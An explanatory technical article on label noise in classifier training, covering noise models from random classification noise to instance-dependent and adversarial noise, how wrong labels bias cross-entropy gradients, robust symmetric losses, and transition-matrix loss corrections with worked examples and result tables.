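# Label noise: how wrong labels are modelled and how they bias gradient updates

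## What label noise is and how it is modelled

Label noise is the difference between the labels a model is trained on and the correct labels. It arises wherever a person or program assigns a category to an example, such as when a radiologist marks a chest X-ray as pneumonia, a crowd worker marks a photograph as a husky, or a script extracts a diagnosis from a health record. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, trace the errors to data too poor to determine the category, mistakes by experts, categories on which experts reasonably disagree, and faults in encoding or transmission. Training adjusts a model to match its labels, so wrong labels change what the model learns. The size of the effect depends on how many labels are wrong and which examples have them.

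### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one of K classes. A neural network classifier uses its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to compute K scores z₁(x), …, z_K(x). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are positive and add up to 1. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

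Training uses a loss to measure how badly the model does on an example. For classification, this is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to the labelled class c. The cross-entropy is near 0 when p_c is near 1, and it grows without limit as p_c falls towards 0.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. The batch's average gradient is a rough estimate of the expected gradient, which is the average over the whole data distribution.

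For one example the gradient has a short formula. Write the label as a vector ỹ with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Since −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j), the slope of the loss with respect to the score z_k is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class, which is p_k − ỹ_k in both cases. The chain rule carries these slopes back to the parameters:

∇ℓ = ∇z(x) (p − ỹ) = Σ_k (p_k − ỹ_k) ∇z_k(x).

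Here ∇z(x) is the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each class score with respect to each parameter. A descent step therefore raises the score of the labelled class and lowers all the others, each in proportion to the gap between the model's probability for that class and the label's value for it.

Suppose a picture shows a cat and the model's probabilities for cat, dog and car are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the label "cat", p − ỹ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the step pushes the cat score up a little. With the label "dog", it is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the step pushes the cat score down and the dog score up. The second vector is nearly three times as long because the model already favoured the right answer. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the label enters the gradient only through p − ỹ, so the Jacobian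 is the same whichever label the picture carries. A network with enough parameters can keep taking such steps until it reproduces the wrong labels in its training set, which is called memorisation.

### True labels, observed labels and the transition matrix

Let y be the correct label of an example and ỹ the observed label, which may be wrong. The clean posterior η(x) gives the probability of each true label given the input x, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) gives the probability of each observed label. For a sharp photograph of a cat, η(x) over cat, dog and car is (1, 0, 0). For a photograph that even a perfect judge could not label with certainty, it might be (0.6, 0.4, 0). With two classes, 0 and 1, η(x) is just the probability of class 1. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class at each input. The clean version uses η and the noisy version uses η̃, so they can pick different classes.

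The transition matrix T(x) links the two posteriors. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an input x of true class i carries the observed label j, so every row adds up to 1. An observed "dog" can come from a dog with a correct label or from a cat or a car with a wrong one, and adding up these routes gives

η̃_j(x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) η_i(x), or in matrix form η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀ η(x).

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) states the relation in this general form, with a matrix that may vary with the input.

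With two classes the matrix has only two free entries: the false-positive rate a, the chance that a true 0 appears in the data as a 1, and the false-negative rate b, the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0. The relation then shrinks to a straight line,

η̃(x) = a + (1 − a − b) η(x) = a + J η(x).

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) derives this line with noise rates that may vary with x. The slope J = 1 − a − b measures how much information the observed label keeps about the true one. At J = 1 the labels are perfect. At J = 0 the observed label has the same distribution whatever the true label is, so it carries no information. When J is below 0, the observed label is misleading, because an observed 1 is evidence for a true 0.

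Observed labels alone do not, in general, determine T and η. Suppose pictures of a certain kind are labelled "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. They may all be cats, with one label in five wrong, or 20% of them may really be dogs, with every label right. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) shows that in general many pairs of T and η give the same η̃. An extra assumption can make it possible to tell them apart, for instance that the data contain some inputs of each class whose true label is certain. The models that follow differ in what they assume about T.

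### Errors that ignore the input

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced the simplest model, random classification noise. There are two classes, and each label is wrong independently with the same probability ε, below one half. Their example is a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The officer sometimes misses contraband, or finds some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's luggage, and each traveller is equally likely to be misclassified. In the notation above, a = b = ε and J = 1 − 2ε. At ε = ½, J is zero and no procedure could recover the rule, so Angluin and Laird exclude that rate. Above one half the labels carry information again, but they fit the opposite rule with noise rate 1 − ε equally well. The model suits settings where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, faulty one classifies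 them, but not a noisy transmission line that also garbles the examples.

Symmetric noise extends this to K classes. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability ε/(K − 1). Some experiments instead redraw the chosen labels from all classes, including the right one, so their published rate is higher than the fraction of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues define their rate this way for their two-class analysis, so only half of the redrawn labels are wrong. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels makes 36% of them wrong. Symmetric noise is a separate concept from a symmetric loss, whose values over all K possible labels add up to a constant. The number of errors is a symmetric loss, because any answer is wrong under exactly K − 1 of the K labels, but cross-entropy is not symmetric.

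Annotators usually confuse a class with particular other classes. They mistake wolves for huskies far more often than for teapots, and Zhu and colleagues use wolves as an example of a confusion whose rate is about the same whatever the background or camera angle. Class-conditional noise models such errors by assuming that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, so T is one fixed matrix. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) is the standard treatment of the two-class version, which later work extended to many classes. The noise is asymmetric when the error rates are unequal. Experiments commonly use a form in which all the errors of a class go to one similar-looking class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) calls this harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels look plausible.

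With two classes, the usual condition is a + b < 1, or J > 0, so one of the two rates may exceed one half. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, most true 1s carry the wrong label, but J is 0.35 and a true 1 is still more likely than a true 0 to be labelled 1. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that a rate can exceed one half when the labels come from a previously trained model that is biased against one class. In the extreme case, called one-sided noise, one of the rates is zero.

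In every model so far, errors are random, meaning that once the true label is fixed, they do not depend on the content of the example. Errors that depend on some feature of the example are systematic.

### Errors that depend on the input

Blurry X-rays are misdiagnosed more often than clear ones. Instance-dependent noise models this by letting T(x) vary with x, but this makes the model more complex. Berthon and colleagues count K² constants for class-conditional noise and K² functions for instance-dependent noise, each defined over inputs that can have ten thousand to a million dimensions. No finite data set determines such functions, so most work adds a restriction.

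One restriction, boundary-consistent noise, assumes that errors are more frequent for inputs closer to the boundary between the classes. Berthon and colleagues instead assume that the probability of an error depends on the input, but which wrong label appears depends only on the true class. In their example, two bird species differ in tail shape. Annotators are more likely to make a mistake when the tail isn't visible in the photograph, but a mistaken annotator picks the other species whether or not the tail is visible.

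Noise models in learning theory instead limit the size of the error rate. With two classes, let r(x) be the probability that the label at x is wrong. Massart noise requires r(x) to stay below one half by a fixed margin at every input. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write the condition as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h, where η is the posterior of the label in the data, written η̃ here. This means r(x) is at most (1 − h)/2, so h = 0.4 allows error rates up to 30%. Random classification noise is the special case in which r(x) is the same everywhere.

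Tsybakov noise lets the error rate come arbitrarily close to one half, provided few inputs have rates that high. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov proposed it in 1999, and Tsybakov refined it in 2004. The share of inputs with r(x) ≥ ½ − t must be at most C·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t, where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = ½ and C = 1, at most 10% of inputs may have an error rate of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% a rate of 0.49 or more. A larger α makes the condition stricter, and the restriction disappears as α falls to 0. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, motivate the condition with blurry images and ambiguous text, for which a uniform bound is too rigid. They also compare it with Massart's condition on logistic regression, where the probability of a label rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across a boundary. Massart's condition forbids inputs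 near the boundary, while Tsybakov's only requires them to be rare.

Both conditions, as used by Massart and Nédélec and by Hanneke and colleagues, concern a single distribution, that of the labels in the data, and the rule to recover is its Bayes classifier. The right answer at x is therefore the more probable label at x, so the error rate cannot exceed one half by definition. Neither condition covers the case where the true label is a fact that annotators can get wrong most of the time. Zhu and colleagues instead apply Tsybakov's inequality to the clean posterior, where it measures how hard the classes are to tell apart and does not limit labelling errors.

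### Mixtures, labellers and adversaries

Some kinds of corruption fit a transition matrix awkwardly or not at all. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed that a data set might be a mixture, in which each example comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − λ and from some other, arbitrary distribution with probability λ. Applied to labelled examples, the mixture can replace the input along with the label, so the data set may contain pictures that belong to none of the classes. A transition matrix for cats, dogs and cars has no row for a picture of a fox labelled "cat". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists this case separately as open-set noise.

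The mutually contaminated distributions model treats each observed class as a mixture of the true classes. Suppose someone collects a folder of cats and a folder of dogs, and each contains some of the other animal. The distribution of pictures in the "cat" folder is then (1 − π) times that of true cats plus π times that of true dogs, and the "dog" folder is a similar mixture with its own proportion. Clayton Scott and colleagues studied this form in 2013. It is closely related to class-conditional noise, since a, b and the true class frequencies determine the mixing proportions. However, the collector chooses the folder sizes, which need not reflect how common cats and dogs are.

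Some models also account for who gave each label. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene gave each labeller a separate hidden confusion matrix, in effect one T per person. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) combines this idea with instance-dependent errors. In its model each example has a single labeller, whose mistakes depend on both the person and the picture, and some labellers are malicious. A malicious labeller gives the class that seems second most likely, because that is the hardest wrong label to spot. Such a labeller is right by accident when that class is the correct one.

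Theorists have studied adversaries of several strengths. In malicious classification noise, the adversary gets access to each example with a fixed probability below one half and then chooses whether to flip its label, perhaps based on everything that came before. Leslie Valiant's older model of malicious errors lets the adversary replace the whole example, including the input. Diochnos shows that a learner can tolerate malicious label flips at any rate below one half, given enough examples and a known upper bound on the rate. If the adversary may also replace the input, a result of Michael Kearns and Ming Li shows that the tolerable rate is slightly below the target error. For example, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 10% once the adversary controls about 9.1% of the examples. An adversary who also picks which examples to corrupt is stronger still, and Diochnos classes that case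 as data poisoning rather than noise.

| Model | What the error may depend on | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise (two classes) | Nothing | One rate ε < ½ |
| Symmetric noise (K classes) | Nothing; all wrong classes equally likely | One rate ε |
| Class-conditional noise, including asymmetric | True class | a + b < 1 with two classes |
| Massart noise | Input | Rate below ½ by a fixed margin |
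| Tsybakov noise | Input | Rate may approach ½ on few inputs |
| General instance-dependent noise | Input and true class | None |
| Huber contamination | Chance alone picks the examples; input and label may both be foreign | Share λ of foreign examples |
| Mutually contaminated distributions | Observed class | Shares of strays add up to less than 1 |
| Labeller-dependent noise | Labeller, and in some versions the input | None in general |
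| Malicious classification noise | Chance picks the examples; an adversary picks the label | Chance of an opening below ½ |

Surveys often group these models under three abbreviations borrowed from the study of missing data, but they do not always define them the same way. Frénay and Kabán use noise "at random" (NAR) for noise that depends only on the true class, and noise "not at random" (NNAR) for noise that also depends on the input. Diochnos classifies Massart and Tsybakov noise as NAR and reserves NNAR for adversarial noise. The names in the table avoid this ambiguity.

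### Two data sets, each 10% wrong

Take 300 pictures, 100 each of cats, dogs and cars, and let the true class of every picture be certain. In the scattered data set the errors are class-conditional. A cat carries the label "dog" with probability 0.2, a dog carries the label "cat" with probability 0.1, and all labels on cars are correct. The transition matrix is

| True class | Observed "cat" | Observed "dog" | Observed "car" |
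|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If errors occur at exactly these rates, 20 cats are labelled "dog" and 10 dogs are labelled "cat". Multiplying each column's entries by the 100 pictures in each true class and adding the results gives the observed counts: 80 + 10 = 90 cats, 20 + 90 = 110 dogs and 100 cars. In total, 30 of the 300 labels, or 10%, are wrong. One-ninth of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, and two-elevenths of those labelled "dog" are cats. For cats and dogs alone, with dog as class 1, a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and J = 0.7.

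The same 30 errors could instead all fall among 50 blurry pictures, 25 of cats and 25 of dogs. If 20 of the blurry cats and 10 of the blurry dogs are mislabelled, 60% of the blurry pictures have a wrong label and the other 250 pictures have none. The noise is then instance-dependent, with two matrices in place of one. For sharp pictures, T(x) is the identity matrix. For blurry ones, the cat row is (0.2, 0.8, 0) and the dog row is (0.4, 0.6, 0). A quarter of the 100 cats are blurry, so the average chance that a cat is labelled "dog" is ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2. The average chance that a dog is labelled "cat" is ¼ × 0.4 = 0.1. The overall matrix, the observed counts of (90, 110, 100) and the 10% error rate are therefore the same as in the scattered set.

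The two sets differ in the noise on individual pictures. In the scattered set, every cat, sharp or blurry, has the noisy posterior (0.8, 0.2, 0), so "cat" is still its most probable label. In the blurry set, a sharp cat has (1, 0, 0) and a blurry cat has (0.2, 0.8, 0). Among the blurry animals in this set, a is 0.8, b is 0.4 and J is −0.2, although J is still 0.7 for cats and dogs as a whole. Of a thousand more blurry cats, about 800 would be labelled "cat" in the scattered set and about 200 in the blurry set.

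## How class-conditional errors change the expected gradient

When errors depend only on the true class, the transition matrix T determines how wrong labels change the average training step. The calculation uses the earlier expressions for the gradient of one example, ∇z(x)(p − ỹ), and the noisy posterior, η̃ = Tᵀη.

Fix an input x and average the gradient over the labels x might carry. The Jacobian ∇z(x) and the model's probabilities p are the same whichever label appears, so only ỹ needs averaging:

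E[∇ℓ | x] = ∇z(x) (p − E[ỹ | x]) = ∇z(x) (p − η̃(x)).

The second step holds because the average of ỹ's k-th entry is the probability that the observed label is k. With correct labels the same steps give ∇z(x)(p − η(x)). The difference between the two is the bias:

bias at x = ∇z(x) (η(x) − Tᵀη(x)).

The model's probabilities p cancel out of the bracket, so better predictions do not make it smaller. But the clean part of the gradient shrinks as p approaches η. At p = η it is zero, and the expected gradient consists entirely of the bias.

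### Symmetric noise adds a pull towards uniform guessing

With the rates of symmetric noise as the entries of T, the relation η̃ = Tᵀη becomes

η̃_j = (1 − ε) η_j + (ε/(K − 1)) (1 − η_j) = s η_j + ε/(K − 1), with s = 1 − εK/(K − 1).

The leftover term ε/(K − 1) equals (1 − s)/K. Writing u for the uniform distribution, whose entries are all 1/K, this becomes η̃ = sη + (1 − s)u. Splitting p in the same proportions, as sp + (1 − s)p, gives

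p − η̃ = s (p − η) + (1 − s) (p − u).

The expected gradient with observed labels is therefore the clean gradient multiplied by s, plus a gradient that would train the model to give every class the same probability. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) derives the same kind of split for the expected value of any loss, under noise that leaves a share s of the labels alone and redraws the rest from all K classes.

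With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, s = 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556. For a picture that is certainly a cat, the target for the cat probability falls from 1 to 0.6, and the target for each other class rises from 0 to 0.044. The table gives the slope of the expected loss with respect to the cat score. When the slope is negative, a descent step raises the score.

| Model's probability for "cat" | Slope with correct labels | Slope with 40% symmetric noise |
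|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.4 |

In the first row the model gives all ten classes the same probability, so the pull towards uniform is zero and the noisy gradient is 0.556 times the clean one. This kind of noise slows the start of training but doesn't change its direction. Once the model gives "cat" a probability above 0.6, the noisy and clean gradients have opposite signs, and the average step on observed labels lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer.

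The same holds for a whole network, where many inputs share the parameters. Take a model with p = η at every input, so that the clean expected gradient is zero, and suppose that η is never exactly 0 or 1. Now multiply all its scores by a common factor, which in a neural network only requires rescaling the last layer. As the factor rises from 1, the expected loss on observed labels changes at the rate

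average over x of Σ_k (p_k − η̃_k) z_k = (1 − s) × average over x of Σ_k (η_k − 1/K) z_k.

Classes with higher scores have higher η_k, so the sum is positive unless every class is equally likely. Gradient descent on the observed labels therefore shrinks the scores and moves the parameters away from the clean optimum.

The noisy Bayes classifier is still the same as the clean one when s is positive, because the entries of η̃ = sη + (1 − s)u are then in the same order as those of η. s is positive when ε < (K − 1)/K, a limit of 90% with ten classes. A model that matched η̃ perfectly would be underconfident, but it would choose the most probable class under the clean labels.

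### Unequal rates move the cut-off

With two classes, let p, η and η̃ stand for the probability of class 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference z₁ − z₀ is p − ỹ, and its average is p − η̃. Substituting η̃ = a + Jη and using 1 − J = a + b,

p − η̃ = p − a − Jη = J (p − η) + (a + b) p − a = J (p − η) + (1 − J) (p − c), with c = a/(a + b).

When J is positive, the noise process is equivalent to keeping the true label with probability J and otherwise replacing it with a random label that is 1 with probability c. The random labels now pull the prediction towards c, which is ½ only when the two error rates are equal.

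Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Then J = 0.6, c = 0.25, and the noisy posterior η̃ ranges from 0.1 when the clean label is certain to be 0 to 0.7 when it is certain to be 1. The noisy Bayes classifier predicts 1 when η̃ > ½, which Natarajan and colleagues prove is equivalent to η > (½ − a)/J. Here the threshold on the clean probability η rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667. An input with η = 0.6 is more likely to be a 1 than a 0, but its observed label is 1 only 46% of the time, so a model that fits the distribution of observed labels perfectly classifies it as 0.

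Only inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.667 change class, so if every input is a clear case, none do. For the scattered set of cats and dogs from the previous section, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.43. A picture in that set that is 55% likely to be a cat is labelled "dog" 51.5% of the time. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, the cut-off is 1.29, which no probability can reach, so the noisy Bayes classifier predicts 0 for every input even though J is positive.

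Someone who knows a and b can undo the shift after training. Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, train a network on the observed labels as they are and move the threshold on its output from ½ to (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.4 in the example. This correction is sensitive to errors in the model's estimate of η̃, because solving η̃ = a + Jη for η divides them by J. The resulting errors in η are 1.7 times as large in the example and 50 times as large at a = b = 0.49.

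For K classes, *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* (Zhang, Lee and Agarwal, 2021) multiplies the trained model's probabilities by the inverse of Tᵀ and predicts the class with the largest result. The paper's bound on this classifier's extra error is proportional to the average error in the model's estimate of η̃ and to the norm of T's inverse. That norm grows without limit as T approaches a matrix with no inverse.

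### Ranking classifiers by their errors

Symmetric noise biases the cross-entropy gradient at every input that is not a toss-up, but it leaves another comparison intact. The 0–1 loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction R of inputs. It disagrees with the observed label if the classifier is right and the label wrong, or if the classifier is wrong and the label does not happen to repeat its mistake. The rate of disagreement is

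(1 − R) ε + R (1 − ε/(K − 1)) = ε + sR.

When s is positive, a classifier with fewer true errors also disagrees with fewer of the observed labels. This holds for any collection of classifiers, even if none is perfect. For example, with two classes and ε = 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the observed labels. Diochnos gives the two-class formula for the disagreement rate, ε + (1 − 2ε)R, where R is the true error rate, and credits it to Angluin and Laird.

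The gap between the two classifiers has shrunk from 5 points to 3, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Diochnos shows that, for a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true one, the number of examples sufficient to find a good rule grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is a known upper bound on the noise rate. That number is 1.6 times its noise-free value when ε is 10%, 25 times when ε is 40% and 2,500 times when ε is 49%.

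The ranking of classifiers can change when the two flip rates differ. If a is the rate for true 0s and b the rate for true 1s, each true 0 that a classifier calls 1 adds 1 − 2a to its expected disagreements with the observed labels, and each true 1 that it calls 0 adds 1 − 2b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, these weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose one classifier wrongly calls 4% of all inputs 1 and 1% 0, for a true error rate of 5%, while another wrongly calls 1% of inputs 1 and 6% 0, for a rate of 7%. On the observed labels, the first classifier's mistakes add 3.6 points of disagreement and the second's add 3.2, so the worse classifier looks better. Natarajan and colleagues correct this by weighting errors on an observed 1 by (1 + b − a)/2 and errors on an observed 0 by (1 + a − b)/2. The expected loss is then (1 − a − b)/2 times the true error rate plus a constant, so it ranks classifiers as clean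 labels would.

Neural network training cannot use the 0–1 loss directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy has a usable gradient, but label noise can change how it ranks models. Suppose there are ten classes, ε = 0.4 and a picture is certainly a cat. One model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6, and both split the rest evenly among the other classes. With correct labels, their losses are 0.01 and 0.51. With observed labels, their expected losses are 2.73 and 1.55, because the confident model gives each wrong label a probability of only about 0.001, so its loss is large on the 40% of occasions when the label is wrong.

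### More data removes the variance and leaves the bias

A larger batch reduces the random variation in the gradient but not the bias caused by wrong labels. In the cat example, where the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the slope for the cat score is −0.1 when the label is "cat" and 0.9 when it is anything else. The slope has an expected value of +0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging over 100 such pictures reduces the standard deviation to 0.049, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.005, but the expected value stays at +0.3, while the correct value is −0.1.

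Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, calculated the mean squared length of the gradient for a logistic model that already has the ideal parameters, under two-class symmetric noise that flips each label with probability ε. For an input with clean probability η, it is proportional to (1 − 4ε)η(1 − η) + ε. If the input's clean label is certain (η is 0 or 1) and ε = 0.2, this expression equals 0.2, whereas correct labels would give 0. The 0.2 is the sum of a variance of ε(1 − ε) = 0.16 and a squared bias of ε² = 0.04, and only the variance averages out over many examples.

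The models in that paper score the individual steps of a solution to a visual reasoning problem. A step counts as correct if at least one of 16 sampled continuations reaches the right answer. With the same number of updates, a model trained on a random quarter of the 565,096 solutions did only moderately worse than one trained on all of them, which the paper attributes to noisy gradients rather than a shortage of data. The paper simplifies the label errors to symmetric flips. But a wrong step gets a positive label if a continuation happens to recover, so most of the actual errors probably mark wrong steps as correct, which would bias the model towards calling steps correct.

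### Losses whose noise term is a constant

One remedy is to choose a loss for which the pull has no gradient. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that any symmetric loss will do. Let the values of the loss L over all K labels add up to a constant C. For an input of true class y, the expected loss under symmetric noise is

(1 − ε) L(y) + (ε/(K − 1)) (C − L(y)) = s L(y) + εC/(K − 1).

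The last term does not depend on the model, so the expected gradient with observed labels is s times the expected gradient with clean labels at every parameter setting. If ε < (K − 1)/K, the two gradients point in the same direction, and the minimiser is unchanged for any family of models and any distribution of inputs.

Mean absolute error (MAE) has the same total over all K possible labels, whatever the model predicts. For a labelled class c, it adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the label vector, which gives 2 − 2p_c. Summing this over the K classes gives 2K − 2. The corresponding total for cross-entropy is −Σ_k log p_k, which grows without limit as any p_k approaches zero.

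MAE achieves this by giving little weight to examples whose labels have low predicted probability. Its slope with respect to the score z_k is 2p_c(p_k − ỹ_k), which is the cross-entropy slope multiplied by 2p_c. If the model is confident that a picture shows a cat and the label is "dog", p_c is tiny and the label has almost no effect. A correct label also has little effect if the model has not yet learned the picture. At the start of training with 100 classes, p_c is about 0.01, so every slope is about one-fiftieth of the cross-entropy slope.

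Experiments show both effects. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on correct labels. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 98% for MAE and 59% for cross-entropy. Without noise, it was 99% for both. They also observed that the MAE gradient quickly saturates, which slows training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With correct labels, MAE reached 17% accuracy and cross-entropy 77%.

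Recent work tries to keep the guarantee without the slow training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that every loss splits, uniquely up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all K labels. For cross-entropy it is −z_c + (1/K) Σ_k z_k, the multi-class unhinged loss, and the two parts of the gradient are

p − ỹ = (u − ỹ) + (p − u).

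The two brackets also explain the pull towards uniform. The first pushes the scores towards the label, and the second restrains them. Noise reduces the expected push to s(u − η) but leaves the restraint at full strength, so the two balance at less confident predictions. Dropping the restraint gives the unhinged loss, whose expected gradient under noise is exactly proportional to the clean one and does not fade on hard examples. However, this loss decreases without bound as the scores grow, so training needs some normalisation of the scores.

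The two new losses, SGCE and α-MAE, lie between the unhinged loss and MAE. SGCE is the symmetric part of generalised cross-entropy, an older loss defined as (1 − p_c^q)/q. Generalised cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals MAE, up to a constant factor, at q = 1. α-MAE is a weighted sum of the unhinged loss (weight 1 − α) and a rescaled MAE (weight α). The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. In the asymmetric case, labels are swapped between similar classes.

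| Loss | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| MAE | 88.8 | 84.3 | 58.7 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 |
| SGCE | 93.1 | 87.6 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 41.1 |
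| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |

The new losses recover most of what MAE loses on CIFAR-100, but lose about three points when the labels are correct. Their advantage largely disappears under asymmetric noise. The theory is also weaker there, because for class-conditional noise Ghosh and colleagues assume that the best model has zero loss on the clean data and that each class's correct label is more probable than any particular wrong one.

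The training schedule also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, holding the learning rate constant and then cutting it to a tenth for the last 5% of training raised accuracy from 42% to 65% with α-MAE and from 45% to 49% with cross-entropy. This change made a bigger difference than the choice of loss among those that trained successfully under the standard schedule.

Asymmetric losses, a looser class, address this weakness. A loss is asymmetric if, for any weighted sum of its values on the K labels in which one label has the largest weight, the prediction that minimises the sum also minimises the loss for that label alone. For an input whose class i is certain, the expected loss on observed labels is a weighted sum with row i of T as the weights. Minimising it therefore gives the same prediction as minimising the loss on the correct label, provided the correct label is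 the most frequent one, whatever the pattern of the errors.

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds losses of both kinds from functions of a single variable. One construction takes the loss for the observed label and subtracts τ times the average loss for the other labels. At τ = 1 this is K/(K − 1) times the symmetric part described above, so the two 2026 proposals are then the same up to a constant factor. Hu and Ma also plot the accuracy of two earlier robust losses on CIFAR-100. With both, accuracy rises quickly at first, then levels off or declines under several kinds of noise as the networks fit the wrong labels, which can happen even when a loss has the correct minimiser on average.

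### Correcting the loss with the transition matrix

If T is known, training can keep the cross-entropy and cancel the bias explicitly. Backward correction does this by replacing the loss for each observed label with a combination of the losses for all labels, chosen so that the average comes out right. In the two-class version of Natarajan and colleagues, with ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ the losses for labels 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

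- for an observed 1: ((1 − a) ℓ₁ − b ℓ₀)/J
- for an observed 0: ((1 − b) ℓ₀ − a ℓ₁)/J.

For a true 1, the two lines have weights 1 − b and b, so the ℓ₀ terms cancel and the ℓ₁ terms sum to ℓ₁((1 − a)(1 − b) − ab)/J = ℓ₁. By the same calculation, a true 0 gives ℓ₀. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, and its expected gradient is the clean gradient.

For cross-entropy, the correction amounts to replacing the label ỹ with (ỹ − a)/J. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.17. The corrected label for a true 1 then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, which matches the true label. Dividing by J also multiplies the label's standard deviation by 1/J and its variance by 1/J². At a = b = 0.49, the corrected labels are 25.5 and −24.5. The guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues has an error term proportional to 1/J, so it weakens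 as J shrinks.

Another problem arises when the model can fit single examples. The slope for an observed 1 is p − 1.5, which is negative even at p = 1, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label. Over many labels for the same input, the observed 0s would balance this, but a network that memorises one label per picture has no other labels to provide that balance.

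*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends backward correction to K classes by multiplying the vector of losses by the inverse of T. It also proposes forward correction, which passes the model's probabilities through the noise process and compares the result with the observed label. The loss for observed label j is −log Σ_i T_ij p_i. When p equals the clean class probabilities η, the corrected probabilities match the distribution of observed labels, so p = η minimizes the expected loss.

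With two classes, the forward-corrected model predicts an observed 1 with probability q = a + Jp. Differentiating −log q or −log(1 − q), and using q − η̃ = J(p − η), gives the expected slope

J² (p − η) × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope of the expected forward-corrected loss is zero at p = η and has the same sign as the clean slope everywhere else, but its size differs. Forward correction therefore preserves the minimiser but gives biased gradients. The minimiser is guaranteed to be preserved only if the model is flexible enough to reach η, whereas backward correction keeps the clean expected loss for any model.

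The three ways of training compare as follows at the clean optimum for an input with η = 0.9, again with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

| Method | Slope if observed label is 1 | Slope if observed label is 0 | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cross-entropy | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Backward correction | −0.60 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Forward correction | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

Forward correction gives much smaller steps, with a standard deviation of 0.11 against 0.80. The expected step that returns p to 0.9 after a small deviation is also smaller, at 0.14 times its size with clean labels. The ratio of the noise to this expected step is 0.8 for both methods, and neither restores the information lost when labels were flipped.

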